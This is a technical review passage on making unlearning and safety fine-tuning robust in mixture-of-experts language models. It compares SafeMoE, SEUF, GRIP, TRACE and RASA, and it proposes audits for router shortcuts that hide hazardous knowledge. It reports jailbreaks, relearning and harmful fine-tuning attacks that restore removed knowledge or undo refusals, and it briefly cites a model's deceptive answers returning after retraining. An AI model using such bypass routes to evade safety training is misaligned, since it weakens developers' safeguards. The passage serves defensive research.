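SafeMoE kept performance on the summaries within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning. With the best of four defences designed for dense models, 13% of OLMoE's responses were still unsafe, as were 11% of Qwen1.5-MoE's and 25% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. SafeMoE did worst when the task was writing database queries, with 17% of OLMoE's responses still unsafe, down from 64%.

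The penalty also worked when all of OLMoE's parameters were trained, including the experts. Unsafe responses fell from 58% to 2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to the model's safety, since the penalty did not directly protect the experts' parameters.

But router scores depend on hidden states, so when the penalty keeps the scores constant in every layer, it also limits how much the hidden states for harmful prompts can change. That limit might preserve refusals even if the choice of expert mattered little. A useful control would constrain the hidden states to a similar degree along directions that don't affect the router.

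Most of the drift in OLMoE occurred in the upper layers, and penalizing only the upper half worked about as well as penalizing every layer. Liang and colleagues repaired experts in early layers, but the findings don't necessarily conflict. Drift tends to build up with depth, whereas Liang and colleagues selected experts by how differently they responded to paired prompts in a single model.

SafeMoE's penalty keeps routes close to the original ones, including those that lead to unsafe answers, so it helps only if the original model handles the prompts safely. When Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE on jailbreaks that already worked on OLMoE, harmlessness rose by only 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the prompt family. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gain was 0.04 to 0.08.

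*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) points out that SafeMoE and RASA both depend on the router continuing to send harmful prompts to the right experts. *SEAL* instead trains shared experts to refuse, since the router can't bypass them. This isn't possible for OLMoE or Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts.

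## What restoring the old route can and cannot show

If restoring the old routes brings the old behaviour back, the bypassed experts can probably still produce it. But this result doesn't show whether rerouting alone would have removed the behaviour, and a failed restoration doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. Separating the effects of the routes and the experts takes four measurements, one for each combination of old or new routes with old or new experts.

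### The four combinations

Suppose a model's accuracy on hazardous questions falls from 0.65 before unlearning to 0.25 afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

| | Old experts | New experts |
|---|---|---|
| Old routes | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| New routes | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Route restoration gives the 0.45 in the top right. To get the 0.30 in the bottom left, a researcher would record the unlearned model's expert selections for each question and make the original model use them.

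Switching from the old routes to the new ones lowers accuracy by 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 with the new experts and by 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35 with the old experts. The difference between these effects, 0.15, is the interaction between routes and experts. Some interaction is likely in any test where accuracy has a floor, because once one change has removed most of the knowledge, the other has little left to remove.

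Now suppose that the bottom-left figure is 0.60 instead of 0.30 and the other three stay the same.

| Effect on accuracy | If the missing figure is 0.30 | If it is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| New routes, with old experts | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| New routes, with new experts | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| New experts, with old routes | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| New experts, with new routes | −0.05 | −0.35 |

In the first case, rerouting alone would have removed almost all the measurable knowledge. In the second, it would have removed very little, because the replacement experts could also answer most of the questions before training changed them. Restoring the old route recovers 0.20 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart, but it does show that some knowledge survives in the bypassed experts.

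Published tests leave out this fourth combination, the original model on the new routes. Liang and colleagues tested the original OLMoE, the fully fine-tuned version, and the fine-tuned version on the original routes. Zhu and colleagues' expert-forcing results cover the unlearned model on its own routes and on the old ones.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that change only the routing. *SEUF*'s router-only unlearning reduced accuracy to chance, but the routes it produced may differ from those that full training produces. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), lowering the router scores of experts that matter for mathematics reduced mathematics accuracy, and raising them improved it. Fine-tuning only the router helped a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model but made Mixtral worse. Routing can therefore change how well a model performs while its experts stay fixed, but none of these experiments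 shows how much routing contributes when the rest of the model is trained too.

### Damage from forced routes

Forcing a model to use routes its router would not select can harm its performance. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects eight of 256 experts in each layer. They kept the number of active experts at eight and changed how the model selected or weighted them.

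| Routing | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on code |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Normal experts, equal weights | 9.95 | 3.11 |
| Experts sampled according to router probabilities | 27.22 | 6.09 |
| Experts chosen at random | 117.39 | 18.69 |

In an unlearning test, damage is unlikely to explain why restoration raises accuracy on hazardous questions, and is more likely to hide some of the recovery. In a safety test, however, damage could disrupt refusals and produce harmful answers. It could also produce nonsense, which a judge would probably label harmless. This problem is most serious for the missing fourth combination, because either damage or a successful shortcut would make the original model fail the hazardous questions.

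The control is a matched random route. For each token and layer, it keeps the experts that the old and new routes share and replaces the rest with experts on neither route. The replacements should have router scores similar to those of the experts they replace. They should also normally run on similar text, because experts can be highly specialised. Chen and Yao found that the 64 most-used experts per layer for Wikipedia text and for code overlapped by 16%, less than the 25% expected by chance. Choosing experts completely at random would make the control too weak, because almost any plausible route would do less damage.

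If the old route lowered harmlessness by 0.40 and matched random routes lowered it by 0.10, about 0.30 of the drop would be specific to the old route.

RASA's small loss under restoration does not rule out damage, even though Liang and colleagues forced it onto the same original routes. RASA had changed the routing much less than full fine-tuning had, so restoration altered less of what the model was already doing.

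### Drift from ordinary fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning can leave a model poorly matched to its old routes. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, ordinary supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the distribution of router probabilities. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benign data made routing on harmful prompts drift.

A benignly fine-tuned copy of the original model can serve as a control. Ideally, its routing should be about as stable as that of the model under test. If restoring the old routes changes both models' behaviour by the same amount, we can learn little from the result about unlearning or safety training. The benign copy will probably still answer the hazardous questions, so in an unlearning test it is mainly useful for checking whether restoration lowers accuracy by damaging the model.

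### Unfamiliar hidden states

Restoring the old route sends inputs to the old experts again, but it does not restore the hidden states those experts used to receive. An intact expert may fail to produce the answer because earlier layers now represent the question differently. Training may also have changed an expert so that it produces refusals only when it receives hidden states from the new route. Restoring the old route could then bring back harmful answers even though the expert has changed.

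Restoring the route layer by layer helps to locate the effect. A researcher can restore each layer on its own, then add layers one at a time, both from the bottom up and from the top down. If restoring one late layer brings back most of the behaviour, the hidden states entering that layer are the same as in ordinary use, and only the layers above it receive unusual inputs. If the behaviour returns only when every layer is restored, mismatches between layers are harder to rule out.

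Another approach is to compare the experts directly. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) measures changes in routes and experts separately, in models with three small LoRA experts per MoE layer. It counts the tokens whose highest-ranked expert changed after unlearning with gradient difference, and it measures the cosine similarity between each expert's outputs before and after unlearning. The similarity isolates changes in an expert's parameters only if both versions receive the same hidden states, such as those recorded from the original model. Even then, the average similarity could stay high despite the loss of a few facts.

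### Changes outside the routed experts

In a restoration test, the "new experts" are tested together with everything else that training changed, including attention and any shared experts. These other parts can matter a great deal. Routed experts hold 89.6% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's parameters, but each token uses only about 1 billion of them. Chen and Yao count another 2.4 billion parameters in attention, embeddings, shared experts and normalization layers.

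Someone who has both models can add a third factor, the old or new versions of all the other parameters, which gives eight combinations instead of four. If putting the old attention parameters into the trained model brings the behaviour back on the new routes, the suppression was at least partly in attention. These hybrids also combine parts that were not trained together, so they need the same controls for damage.

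### Selections without weights

The trained router may give a restored expert very little weight. In the toy layer, expert 2 drops out when its score reaches 1.14 and expert 1's reaches 2.36. If a researcher forces the layer to run both experts again but keeps those scores, expert 2's weight is 0.23 instead of the original 0.38. Only 2.3 of the 3.8 points return, even though expert 2 is intact.

Zhu and colleagues' procedure restores only the set of experts, not their routing weights, so it may underestimate how much knowledge those experts still hold. Running the test with the old selections alone, and then with the old routing weights as well, would show how much difference the weights make. The second run can also reveal dominance.

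The code that forces the routes must preserve any rescaling of the routing weights. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the selected experts' probabilities add up to only 0.18 on average, so the model multiplies them by about 5.5 so that they sum to 1. Removing that step lowered MMLU accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. If the code accidentally omitted it, the drop could easily be mistaken for an effect of the route.

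### Routes for the prompt and for the answer

Liang and colleagues restored the original routes only for the prompt, so the model could still use the new routes to refuse while generating its answer. Their test may therefore have understated how much safety depended on rerouting. This limitation matters less for multiple-choice questions, where the model can answer immediately after the prompt.

For longer answers, a researcher can run both models side by side. After each new token, the original model processes the text so far, and the trained model uses the experts that the original selected. This roughly doubles the computation, but it defines an old route even for text that the original would not have written. Comparing prompt-only restoration with full restoration would show whether the route has its effect while the model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer.

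### When restoration brings nothing back

If restoring the old route doesn't bring back the old behaviour, that behaviour may still be present in attention, shared experts or routed experts outside that route. The bypassed experts may also need a little retraining before they work with the new hidden states. Relearning can detect some of the behaviour that restoration misses.

Tests that don't change a model's parameters can miss nearly all the accuracy that retraining restores. In one of Xu and colleagues' dense models, forget-set accuracy was 0.03% under prompt attacks and jailbreaks but 78.2% after retraining. However, retraining on the forget set can also teach the model the answers again rather than recover what it had retained.

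*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by splitting the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. The model unlearns both parts, relearns 80% of the material and then answers questions about the other 20%. Recovery on that 20% is much better evidence of surviving knowledge. As a different precaution, one test in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) retrains the model on 1,000 examples from the retain set, which should not contain the unwanted behaviour.

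The amount of retraining also matters. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that gave deceptive answers 2 to 3% of the time after retraining on ten examples and 88% of the time after retraining on 25. A test that stopped at ten would have made the unlearning look robust. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a strong competitor both degrade after one pass through the forget set.

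A model can also seem to resist relearning because it no longer works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining raised a Llama-3.1-8B model's accuracy on WMDP questions by 0.27 after RMU and by 0.30 after an RMU variant, but models whose general abilities had collapsed recovered little. Low recovery is therefore evidence of erasure only if the model still does well on other tasks.

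There is much less evidence from MoE models. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report a relearning test. The closest evidence is from Kim and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning experiments, where training only small additions to attention undid several models' refusals. The experts therefore probably already had most of what the harmful answers required. But those models had gone through their developers' usual safety training, and nobody had first checked them for a router shortcut.

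MoE models also allow a more specific relearning test, which is to train only the routers on one part of the forget set and test the model on the rest. This would show whether the existing experts can produce the missing answers under different routing. A large recovery would be strong evidence that the experts still hold the knowledge, because their parameters would not have changed. Comparing the relearned routes with the original ones would show whether the model was using the bypassed experts again or other experts that hold the same knowledge.

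### An audit with both models

Someone who has the original and trained models can combine these tests in the following order:

1. **Prepare the questions.** Use forget-set questions, retain-set questions and unrelated text, including reworded prompts that did not appear in training. Set aside part of the forget set for the relearning test.
2. **Check the behaviour.** Confirm that the unwanted behaviour has fallen and that the trained model's general abilities have not collapsed.
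3. **Measure the selection shift.** Run the same text through both models with the same software and numerical precision. Report the results by layer and separately for each set of inputs, and compare them with a benignly fine-tuned copy.
4. **Test all four combinations.** Restore selections alone, then selections and weights together. Test general ability in every combination too.
5. **Run the controls.** Repeat the forced-route tests with matched random routes and on the benign copy.
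6. **Locate the effect.** Restore the route layer by layer and swap the attention parameters and shared experts separately. For written answers, compare restoration during the prompt with restoration throughout.
7. **Try relearning.** Increase the amount of retraining in steps, first with only the routers trainable and then with the whole model. Test on the part of the forget set that was set aside.

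Every version should be tested on the same questions. Zhu and colleagues forced routes only on questions whose expert selection had shifted, but the normal accuracies they compare against match their results for the whole benchmark. If the two figures cover different questions, part of the gap may come from the questions rather than the routes.

Using the same questions also makes small effects easier to detect. Chen and Yao calculate that a test with 2,000 questions can detect a difference of about 1 percentage point if it compares two versions question by question. If it compares only their overall scores, the smallest detectable difference is about 3 points.

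If matched random routes have much smaller effects than the real ones, the four combinations suggest these explanations:

| Trained model on old routes | Original model on new routes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old behaviour returns | Old behaviour disappears | The bypassed experts kept the behaviour, and rerouting alone was enough to remove it from the output. |
| Old behaviour returns | Old behaviour remains | The bypassed experts kept the behaviour, but training also had to change other parameters. |
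| Old behaviour stays absent | Old behaviour disappears | Rerouting alone would have been enough, but training also changed the old experts or other parts of the model. |
| Old behaviour stays absent | Old behaviour remains | Changes to parameters other than the routers explain most of the result. |

Most real results will fall between these extremes. In the last two rows, the behaviour may be gone, or it may be hidden in a way that restoring the old route can't undo. Relearning on separate material is the best available test for telling these apart, but a model that doesn't recover the behaviour this way might still do so with more data or a different training method.

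### Testing without the original model

An auditor who has only the trained model can't restore the old routes or fill in the top-left and bottom-left cells of the comparison. A public earlier version of the same model may provide approximate routes. Otherwise the auditor has to search for routes that work. Trying them at random is impractical because Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 1.4 trillion possible selections of eight experts in each layer. Relearning with only the routers trainable is more practical because gradients guide the search towards useful routes. If this recovers the answers, it shows that the experts can still produce them, but the original model may have used different experts.

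The auditor can also run relearning tests with all parameters trainable and try different prompts. These tests can show that the behaviour survives, but they can't show whether rerouting hid it.

An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can still reword questions, add worked examples and try jailbreaks. They may also be able to run a relearning test if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Zhu and colleagues' prompt tests show that outputs alone can reveal surviving knowledge. But outputs alone can't distinguish a router shortcut from suppression in attention or inside the experts. An outside auditor would therefore have to rely on the developer, which has both models, to run the restoration tests and publish the results with their controls.

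## Training methods that prevent the shortcut

Preventing a router shortcut during training is better than detecting it afterwards. The main methods are SEUF, GRIP and TRACE for unlearning, and RASA for safety fine-tuning. Xie, Lin and colleagues presented TRACE in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (June 2026).

| Method | What it trains | How it deals with routing | Scale or cost |
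|---|---|---|---|
| SEUF | One expert and its layer's router | Adds a loss that favours the chosen expert | Trains 0.06% of parameters |
| GRIP | The whole model | Restricts router updates, or realigns the routers afterwards | 1.71 or 1.21 times the training time |
| TRACE | Experts that run unusually often on the forget set | Gives more weight to retained tokens that reach those experts | About 5% more time for the weighting |
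| RASA | Safety-critical experts and routers, in turn | Freezes routers while repairing experts, then trains them towards safe routes | Trains 10–15% of experts per layer |

### SEUF: training one expert

SEUF, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, starts by ranking experts by the weight they receive on the forget set. An expert's score is

s_i = (1/Z) Σ_j (1/L_j) Σ_t g_{i,t}

where Z is the number of texts, L_j is the number of tokens in text j, and g_{i,t} is expert i's routing weight for token t, or zero if the expert doesn't run. The ranking is stable: a sample of 100,000 tokens picked 94% of the same top experts as the full forget set.

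SEUF then trains only the highest-ranked expert in the model and the router in its layer. It works with any unlearning loss, to which it adds an anchor loss:

L_anchor = Σ_i (g_i − a_i)²

Here a_i is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all others. Suppose SEUF chooses expert 2 in the toy layer. With softmax over all experts, the two experts that run have weights of 0.45 and 0.27, so the loss is 0.45² + (0.27 − 1)² ≈ 0.73. The loss reaches zero only if expert 2 gets all the weight. The anchor loss therefore pushes the router towards the chosen expert rather than preserving the original routing.

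In the WMDP experiments, SEUF raised MMLU accuracy by 0.01 to 0.23 for all four unlearning methods in both Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The largest gain was for gradient difference in Qwen1.5-MoE, where MMLU accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.53 and WMDP accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.24. In two of the DeepSeek runs, WMDP accuracy was 0.02 to 0.03 higher with SEUF, so some of the MMLU gain in those runs may come from weaker forgetting.

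The anchor loss seems to matter little. When Zhuang and colleagues removed it from a DeepSeek run on RWKU, MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.549 to 0.544, and the forget-set score was zero either way. Most of the gain probably comes from training a single expert. With all earlier layers frozen, the hidden states that reach the expert's layer can't change, so freezing that layer's router too would keep its selections the same without an anchor loss. Later layers could still select different experts, because they receive the trained expert's new output.

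A comparison with randomly chosen experts makes it less clear what SEUF removes. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, applying RMU to a random expert lowered WMDP accuracy to 0.27, slightly below the 0.29 for the highest-ranked expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, doing so lowered it only to 0.35. So at least in DeepSeek, forgetting didn't depend on training the expert most involved in the topic. The trained expert may instead have disrupted the hidden states that later layers need to produce the answer.

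### GRIP: restricting the router

GRIP, from Zhu and colleagues, lets unlearning change the whole model but limits how each router row can move. Let Δθ_j be the change to expert j's row and x the hidden state of a retained input:

- If the original router selected expert j for x, then Δθ_j · x = 0, so the expert's score stays the same.
- If it did not, then Δθ_j · x must be no larger than the expert's selection margin, so the expert can't replace a selected one.

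As long as the hidden states don't change, these two rules keep the same experts selected for every retained input they cover. They also leave the routing weights unchanged when the softmax covers only the selected experts.

Zhu and colleagues tried a stricter version that fixes every expert's score on every retained input. With RMU, it kept MMLU accuracy at 0.68 but left WMDP accuracy at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for GRIP.

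### A projection in two dimensions

Suppose the toy layer's hidden states have only two entries, and a training step would change expert 2's router row by (−0.20, −0.40). Three inputs matter:

- A = (2, 1) is a retained input that uses expert 2.
- B = (3, −1) is a retained input that doesn't use expert 2, which has a selection margin of 0.3.
- F = (1, 2) is a forget-set input that uses expert 2, with a lead of 0.3 over expert 3.

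To hold A's score constant, GRIP removes the part of the update that lies along A. The update would change A's score by −0.80, and A's squared length is 5, so GRIP adds 0.80/5 = 0.16 times A to the update. The corrected update is (0.12, −0.24).

This would raise B's score by 0.60, which is 0.30 more than the margin allows. B's squared length is 10, so GRIP subtracts 0.30/10 = 0.03 times B. That brings B's score within the margin but changes A's score again. Alternating between the two corrections eventually gives (0.06, −0.12), which satisfies both rules.

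| Update to expert 2's row | Change in score on A | Change on B | Change on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (−0.20, −0.40) | −0.80 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| After correcting for A: (0.12, −0.24) | 0 | +0.60 | −0.36 |
| After then correcting for B: (0.03, −0.21) | −0.15 | +0.30 | −0.39 |
| After alternating: (0.06, −0.12) | 0 | +0.30 | −0.18 |

The original update would have made the router drop expert 2 for F. The final update doesn't, because the 0.18 fall is smaller than expert 2's lead.

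Hidden states in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2,048 entries. According to Zhu and colleagues, the retained inputs that use a given expert typically span only about 50 directions, so GRIP stores those directions and removes them from each update. It then samples retained inputs to check the margins and corrects any violations, for up to about 100 rounds.

The published procedure probably doesn't satisfy the rules exactly. Its pseudocode corrects for inputs like A only once, before it handles inputs like B, so it could stop at the third row of the table. It also appears to correct gradients before AdamW turns them into updates. Because AdamW rescales each entry separately, a first gradient proportional to (0.06, −0.12) would produce an update with two entries of equal size, which would change A's score. Such errors were probably small in practice, since the RS values are high.

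### Realigning the routers after training

GRIP's alternative runs ordinary unlearning first and corrects the routers once at the end. For each layer, let X hold the original hidden states of the retained inputs and X̃ their hidden states after unlearning. The method looks for a new router Θ′ that gives the new states the same scores that the original router Θ gave the old ones:

Θ′X̃ ≈ ΘX

The least-squares solution is

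Θ′ = ΘX X̃ᵀ (X̃X̃ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is 10⁻⁶ and keeps the calculation numerically stable. If unlearning had merely rotated all the hidden states, for instance, this would rotate the router rows in the same way and restore every score. A layer passes if its new scores have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the old ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend the training-time version for layers that fail.

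Realignment takes less time because it happens once, but it leaves the routers unrestricted while the model unlearns. The routers can then send hazardous questions away from the experts that hold the answers, so training doesn't change those experts. Zhu and colleagues ran their expert-forcing test only on the training-time version, so it is unclear how much knowledge survives in the experts after realignment.

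The method's RS values of 0.99 to 1.00 may also be less impressive than they look. The paper's memory calculation assumes 2,048 retained inputs, and a router row has the same number of adjustable entries, so it can usually match all 2,048 scores almost perfectly. A high RS is therefore informative only if it is measured on inputs that were not used in the correction.

### GRIP's results

The table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on MMLU after unlearning WMDP's cybersecurity material, with RS in brackets. The original model's accuracy was about 0.70. KL minimization combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

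| Unlearning method | Ordinary | SEUF | GRIP during training | GRIP realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.44 (0.90) | 0.51 (0.94) | 0.55 (0.99) |
| KL minimization | 0.35 (0.42) | 0.49 (0.89) | 0.58 (0.94) | 0.59 (1.00) |
| NPO | 0.48 (0.45) | 0.53 (0.91) | 0.62 (0.97) | 0.59 (0.99) |
| RMU | 0.35 (0.43) | 0.58 (0.89) | 0.65 (0.96) | 0.66 (0.99) |

Zhu and colleagues trained each version to about the same WMDP accuracy, so GRIP's advantage didn't come from weaker unlearning. The exception is NPO, where accuracy stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 with ordinary unlearning and SEUF but fell to 0.25 to 0.29 with GRIP, so GRIP produced stronger unlearning and still kept its advantage.

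But stable routing isn't enough to protect a model's abilities. When the same model unlearned news articles from MUSE with gradient difference, it scored 4.3 on questions about retained articles with ordinary training and 11.4 with GRIP. A dense model in the original MUSE study scored 44.6. With GRIP, the model lost most of this knowledge even though its retained inputs used nearly the same experts as before (RS was 0.96).

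GRIP's large advantage over a frozen router is also hard to explain. With RMU, the frozen router gave an RS of only 0.57 and a retained accuracy of 0.32, yet it satisfies both of GRIP's rules, because an update of zero leaves every score unchanged. Zhu and colleagues attribute the frozen router's poor results to representation drift, but the training-time version of GRIP can't do much about drift either, since it mustn't change the retained scores. RMU also sends no gradient to routers beyond the layer where its loss applies, so GRIP has almost nothing to restrict in those routers.

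The GRIP run must therefore have caused less drift in the first place. Perhaps the frozen-router run needed more training to reach the same WMDP accuracy. Or perhaps the other parameters had to change less in the GRIP run because its routers could still change how they handled hazardous questions. In that case, some of GRIP's benefit would come from the kind of router change it is supposed to prevent.

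### What the restriction leaves open for hazardous questions

GRIP does not directly limit how forget-set inputs are routed. It relies on the router rows that these inputs share with retained inputs, so the protection it gives depends on how similar the hidden states of the two sets of inputs are.

For a forget-set token with hidden state x, the gradient on a router row is a multiple of x. If a fraction ρ of x's squared length lies in the directions that GRIP removes, then under plain gradient descent the token's score changes 1 − ρ times as fast as it would without GRIP. In the example, A's direction accounts for 64% of F's squared length, so the first correction reduces the change in F's score from −1.00 to −0.36. If ρ were 0.9, rerouting would take about ten times as many steps. It could still happen within the 10,000 steps that Zhu and colleagues allow, unless the experts lose the knowledge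 first or the margins prevent it.

They also tried restricting routing on both the retain and forget sets. Retained accuracy and RS were almost the same as with GRIP, at 0.64 and 0.96, but training took 2.10 times as long as ordinary unlearning, and WMDP accuracy didn't fall below 0.31, compared with 0.24 for GRIP. They conclude that restricting routing on the forget set adds no protection. But if the retain-set restrictions had already prevented most rerouting of hazardous questions, adding restrictions on the forget set should have made little difference to forgetting. The higher WMDP accuracy suggests that GRIP's routers had been contributing to the forgetting.

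In the expert-forcing test, going back to the original experts recovered only 3 percentage points after GRIP, compared with 11 after ordinary unlearning. This is somewhat reassuring, but forcing restores only the choice of experts, not their routing weights. In the example, the final update lowers expert 2's weight on F from 0.38 to 0.34 without changing which experts run, and many such steps could make expert 1 dominant. Researchers would need to measure both RS and routing weights on the forget set to settle the question.

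### TRACE: protecting the experts that unlearning changes most

Unlearning can damage useful abilities even without any rerouting, as Xie and colleagues point out. With gradient difference, the gradient on an expert is

−p_f · ḡ_f + λ · p_r · ḡ_r

Here p_f and p_r are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that reach the expert, ḡ_f and ḡ_r are the average gradients from those tokens, and λ is the weight on the retain loss.

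Suppose an expert processes 40% of forget-set tokens but only 5% of retain-set tokens. With λ = 1, the average forget gradient counts eight times as much as the average retain gradient, so the expert can lose useful abilities. Raising λ to 8 would balance the two for this expert. But for an expert that processes 10% of both sets, retention would then count eight times as much as forgetting.

TRACE trains only the experts that run unusually often on the forget set. It sets the threshold with a standard outlier rule, the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. For example, if the middle half of experts each run on 4 to 8% of forget-set tokens, the threshold is 14%.

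It then gives more weight to retained tokens that reach those experts. In each batch, it looks for token weights α, none below 1, that minimise

‖Mᵀα/N − p_f‖² + γ‖α − 1‖²

M records which retained tokens use which selected experts, N is the number of retained tokens, and p_f now lists the forget-set rates of all the selected experts. The first term makes each expert's weighted share of retained tokens match its share of forget-set tokens. The second keeps the weights close to 1.

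Xie and colleagues tested TRACE on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They compared it with SEUF and with ESFT, an older fine-tuning method that selects several experts in each layer.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
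| SEUF | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| ESFT | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| TRACE without token weights | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| TRACE | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the improvement over gradient difference comes from training only the selected experts. The token weights add 0.01 to 0.02. They appear to matter more on MUSE's book task, where Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on retained material was 55 without them and 66 with them. The score of 66 is higher than the original model's 62, probably because training on the retain set taught the model something new.

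It isn't clear how the token weights could have such a large effect. Suppose 5 of 100 retained tokens use an expert that processes 40% of forget-set tokens. To match that rate, each of the five would need a weight of 8. But with γ = 0.1, the smallest value Xie and colleagues tested, the formula gives each a weight of only 1.03. Tokens that use many selected experts get larger weights, but with γ = 10 and 1,000 retained tokens in a batch, no weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B could exceed 1.04. Xie and colleagues report stable results from γ = 0.1 to γ = 10 and conclude that TRACE is robust to this choice, but the weights may have been close to 1 throughout, unless their code scales the two terms differently.

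Changing the retain data gave better evidence for their explanation. Gradient difference did about as well as TRACE when the retain set contained biology and cybersecurity texts instead of general Wikipedia articles. These texts were routed more like the forget set, so they reached more of the experts that needed protection. But they also covered related subjects, which could have helped regardless of routing.

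TRACE may not prevent router shortcuts. It doesn't update the routers' parameters, but changing experts in several layers can still shift the hidden states that later routers receive, and so cause rerouting. The main experiments measure forgetting and general ability, so they can't show whether the original experts kept the hazardous knowledge.

### One expert or many?

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that training just one expert is best. With gradient ascent on WMDP, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's MMLU accuracy was 0.51 after training one expert, 0.47 after training six in the same layer and 0.26 after training six across different layers. They suggest that updates within a layer partly cancel out, while updates in different layers disrupt the model more widely. On RWKU, Qwen1.5-MoE was also most accurate with one expert (0.57), but its accuracy was lower with six in the same layer (0.26) than with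 six across layers (0.39).

Gradient ascent is also a harsh test because it has no retain loss, so nothing protects the additional experts being trained. Even so, training more experts doesn't always do more harm. In Mixtral, ESFT with gradient ascent trained 14% of the parameters and kept MMLU accuracy at 0.639, while SEUF trained 0.41% and kept it at 0.636. Both had a WMDP accuracy of 0.26.

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of experts and the treatment of the router independently in a two-by-two experiment with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. "Penalty" is their version of SEUF's anchor loss, and "projection" is GRIP's restriction. The last column shows how many percentage points of WMDP accuracy came back when they forced the model to use the original experts.

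| Router | Experts trained | WMDP accuracy | Retained accuracy | RS | Recovered by forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | One | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 8 |
| Penalty | All | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Projection | One | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Projection | All | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 3 |

Training one expert preserved more ability than training all of them when the penalty was used, but with the projection, training all of them was better and much less knowledge came back. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result of training all experts with the penalty to routing drift, which the penalty fails to prevent and training every expert amplifies.

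The RS values don't support this explanation. Retained accuracy differed by 0.11 between the first two rows, but RS differed by only 0.01. Training all the experts may have damaged their other abilities directly, or changed routing weights and the routing of a few important tokens in ways that an average RS can't show. These were also single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Whether the retain data protects the trained experts seems to matter more for keeping general ability than how many experts are trained. TRACE trained many experts and kept more ability than SEUF in both models. The forcing results suggest that training more experts is better for removing the knowledge itself, at least when the router's changes are restricted, but they come from one model and one unlearning method.

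### RASA: repairing experts before changing routes

RASA, the safety fine-tuning method from Liang and colleagues, keeps expert repair and router training apart so that the router can't lower the loss by avoiding unsafe experts. Each round has two phases:

1. **Repair the experts.** RASA freezes the routers and trains only the safety-critical experts to answer successful jailbreaks with refusals. Another language model writes the refusals in varied wording so that the experts don't just memorise one phrase.
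2. **Train the routers.** RASA freezes the experts and averages the router's probabilities over the refused prompts in each layer. It then trains the routers to bring the average for jailbreaks closer to this target, using KL divergence as the loss.

The second phase reroutes jailbreaks, so on its own it could create the shortcut that RASA is meant to prevent. Liang and colleagues report that training only the routers left the experts unrepaired and made the model vulnerable to new routes. Training only the experts made OLMoE refuse more harmless prompts. For one family of jailbreaks, its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 0.24 without the router phase, compared with 0.12 with both phases. This is probably because repairing the experts changes the hidden states, which sends more harmless prompts to experts that have learned to refuse.

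Training experts and routers at the same time also did worse than alternating between them, which Liang and colleagues attribute to conflicting gradients. Giving either phase more steps than the other didn't help.

When the training data included all three jailbreak families, the share of harmless responses rose from 0.10–0.47 to 0.98–1.00 in OLMoE and from 0.04–0.09 to 1.00 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a separate set of harmful requests, OLMoE's share rose from 0.20–0.25 to 0.87–0.99. General ability did not decline, with OLMoE scoring 0.42 on MMLU compared with 0.38 before.

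RASA was weaker against attacks spread over several messages. On a fixed set of such conversations, OLMoE trained with RASA gave harmless responses 68% of the time, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so 76% of the time. When the attackers adapted to the model's answers, a version of RASA extended to conversations raised the share of harmless responses from 20% to only 45–55%.

The router loss compares averages, so two jailbreak tokens could swap all their experts with each other without changing the loss. RASA also needs a model that already refuses the plainly worded version of each request, because otherwise there is no safe route to copy.

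### Is the original route the right target?

GRIP treats the original model's routing on retained inputs as correct, even though a model that had never seen the forget set might route them differently. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a problem when the forget set is large or closely related to the retained material. But they argue that retraining a large model is too expensive and that preserving the old routes works well in practice. GRIP would also preserve any biases in the original routers.

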